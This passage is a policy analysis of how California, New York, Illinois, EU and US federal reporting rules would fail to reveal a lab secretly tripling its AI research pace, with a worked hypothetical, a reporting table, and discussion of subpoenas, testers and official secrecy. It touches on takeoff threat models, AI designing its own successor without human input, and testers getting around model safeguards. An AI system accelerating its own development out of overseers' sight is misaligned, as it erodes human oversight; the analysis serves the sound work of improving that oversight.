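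Rules that apply when a model is released also give labs a reason to delay release. During a 30-day review, a lab progressing at triple speed would make three months of ordinary progress, so the model would be that far out of date when customers and the public first saw it. If using a model internally involves less paperwork, labs have more reason to withhold their best one.

The thresholds also leave out some models. According to Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. If he counted computing power as the statutes do, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, most of those models are not "frontier models" in California or New York. A software-driven takeoff would make this worse, because better algorithms let a lab build a stronger model with less computing power. A well-funded start-up that sold nothing would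 fall below the revenue threshold and would not have to file internal-use summaries, however capable its models were.

### A lab that triples its pace in secret

Suppose a lab with offices in California and New York sells a model in Europe in December 2026 and then releases nothing for six months. From 1 January 2027, its pace of progress rises steadily until it has tripled at the end of June, so the lab makes 12 months of ordinary progress in six. Its internal models exceed all the computing thresholds, and no accident occurs.

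| Rule | What the lab must send | Must it mention the speedup? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal use | A summary around the end of March and another around the end of June | Only if its own risk assessment covers it |
| RAISE Act, internal use | Similar summaries, unless the state accepts a slower schedule | Same, unless the state adds a rule |
| State transparency reports | Nothing, because it releases no model | No |
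| State incident reports | Nothing | No |
| RAISE Act registration | Names, addresses and major owners, by 1 January | No |
| EU notification | Notice that a new model will pass 10^25 operations, if the lab means to sell it | No |
| EU model report | An update on December's model by about June | No, though it should describe how that model helps develop others |
| US voluntary framework | Probably nothing before a release is near | Unknown, because the text is secret |

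The state summaries are the only reports likely to reveal the speedup, and even they would lag behind it. In March the lab could truthfully report an average speedup of 1.5 for the quarter when its speedup had already reached 2. In June it could report 2.5 when its speedup had reached 3. If the lab had told California that it would report every six months, officials would hear nothing until the lab had made all 12 months of progress.

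A lab might also conclude in its assessment, perhaps correctly, that the risk was low. An official who was looking for danger, and had no reason to ask about the pace of AI progress, would then find the summary reassuring. The official would need help from technical staff to recognise that "researchers now complete most experiments with AI" could describe the start of a takeoff.

The public would probably receive no information. The most likely exception is a change to the lab's published framework, because both states require a company to publish and explain any material change within 30 days. If the lab approached one of its own thresholds in March and raised it, outsiders could read the new version by the end of April. A lab that publicly denied the speedup might also violate the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but saying nothing would be legal.

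Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 is the closest real case to a rapid takeoff. SB 53 was in force the whole year, but the public learned the most from METR's study, which Anthropic had volunteered for, and from the company's own publications and share-sale filing. California officials may have learned of it earlier, but outsiders can't tell because the summaries labs send the state under SB 53 are confidential.

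### What governments could find out in other ways

Congress could subpoena the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz, who credits the journalist Kelsey Piper with suggesting a subpoena of Anthropic, thinks lawmakers should ask for the full METR report and everything else the company and its chief executive know. A congressional committee can order a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify, and it does not have to accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse. It can also publish what it gets, which makes a subpoena more useful to the public than a confidential filing.

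The procedure is slow, though, because companies can negotiate for months about what to hand over. The party that controls the committee also has to want the information, and lawmakers have to know what to ask for. They know about the redacted evidence on Anthropic only because METR disclosed that it existed. If a lab had never invited an evaluator, a committee would have to guess which documents to demand or wait for a whistleblower.

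A US administration could require reports from every lab at once. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence, that made companies report the training of very large models and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar order could require labs to report any speedup in their progress, if the act's powers remained in force and survived a challenge in court. The European Commission can demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models and can test the models itself.

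Securities law requires less disclosure than Anthropic's filing might suggest. A company selling shares must tell investors about its main risks. Once its shares trade, it must file quarterly accounts and report certain events within four business days. Faster research is not one of those events, and US law imposes no general duty to disclose every important fact immediately. Labs that stay private disclose far less. Google DeepMind is one part of Alphabet, which could describe a takeoff there in a sentence about investment in AI.

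Government testers have more access to the models. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave American and British testers non-public versions of their models' safeguards, and that the labs strengthened the safeguards after the testers found ways around them. This work shows that testers can handle secret material, but they usually look for weaknesses in one model's safeguards, which does not measure how fast the lab is improving. To measure that, testers would need the scores of successive internal models and the dates when staff first used them, as METR did.

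Intelligence agencies may help least with labs in their own country. US law restricts spying on American companies, so the US government might find it legally easier to learn about a secret takeoff at a Chinese lab than at an American one. Foreign agencies are not held back by these restrictions.

### Whether officials would tell the public

The federal government's record in 2026 suggests that the public often would not learn what labs tell it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials declined to produce key documents despite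 an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. They include the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, which the government withheld under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal government advice. The nonprofit had also asked which "trusted partners" take part and what legal authority the framework rests on.

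Some secrecy about test results is reasonable because the results could help hackers, but secrecy about the rules themselves is harder to justify. Outsiders who can't read the rules can't tell whether the framework covers internal models, so they can't treat the government's silence as a sign that nothing is happening.

The results may reach only a few officials in any case. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If testers found a takeoff, political staff might decide who else heard about it. Those staff could have reasons to keep it quiet, such as preserving a military advantage or avoiding a market panic.

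State officials are not much freer to speak. From January 2027, California must publish anonymized yearly findings about safety incidents and whistleblower reports, but the law does not require it to include anything from the internal-use summaries. New York's annual report, which starts in 2028, may include anything its AI office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, except trade secrets and other sensitive details. The office could use the report to tell legislators that research at the labs had accelerated, but the lab in the example would have finished its six months of secret progress half a year earlier.

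New York's office is also new. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened its registration website on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would let more experts see the summaries and make it more likely that one of them recognised a takeoff, but the summaries would remain closed to the public.

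Officials' actions might still reveal that they were worried, though not necessarily why. The export controls in June were visible to every customer who lost access to Anthropic's models, and a sudden order to stop training would be hard to hide.

Illinois's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is the first to require independent safety audits, according to MoFo's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says large developers must have an audit every year from 2028 and publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditors will examine risks and safeguards, so whether they measure the pace of research will depend on how broadly they interpret that task.

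California may change the point at which its requirements apply. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successor without human input. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to act quickly after taking office in January. Testing during training could reveal a fast-improving model before any release, and enforcing a cap on self-improvement would require measuring it.

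Federal opposition could stop much of this reporting. DWT warns that the California and New York laws are prime targets for an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI rules. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If a lab ran a takeoff under a federal contract that required secrecy, it might not have to tell California anything about it.
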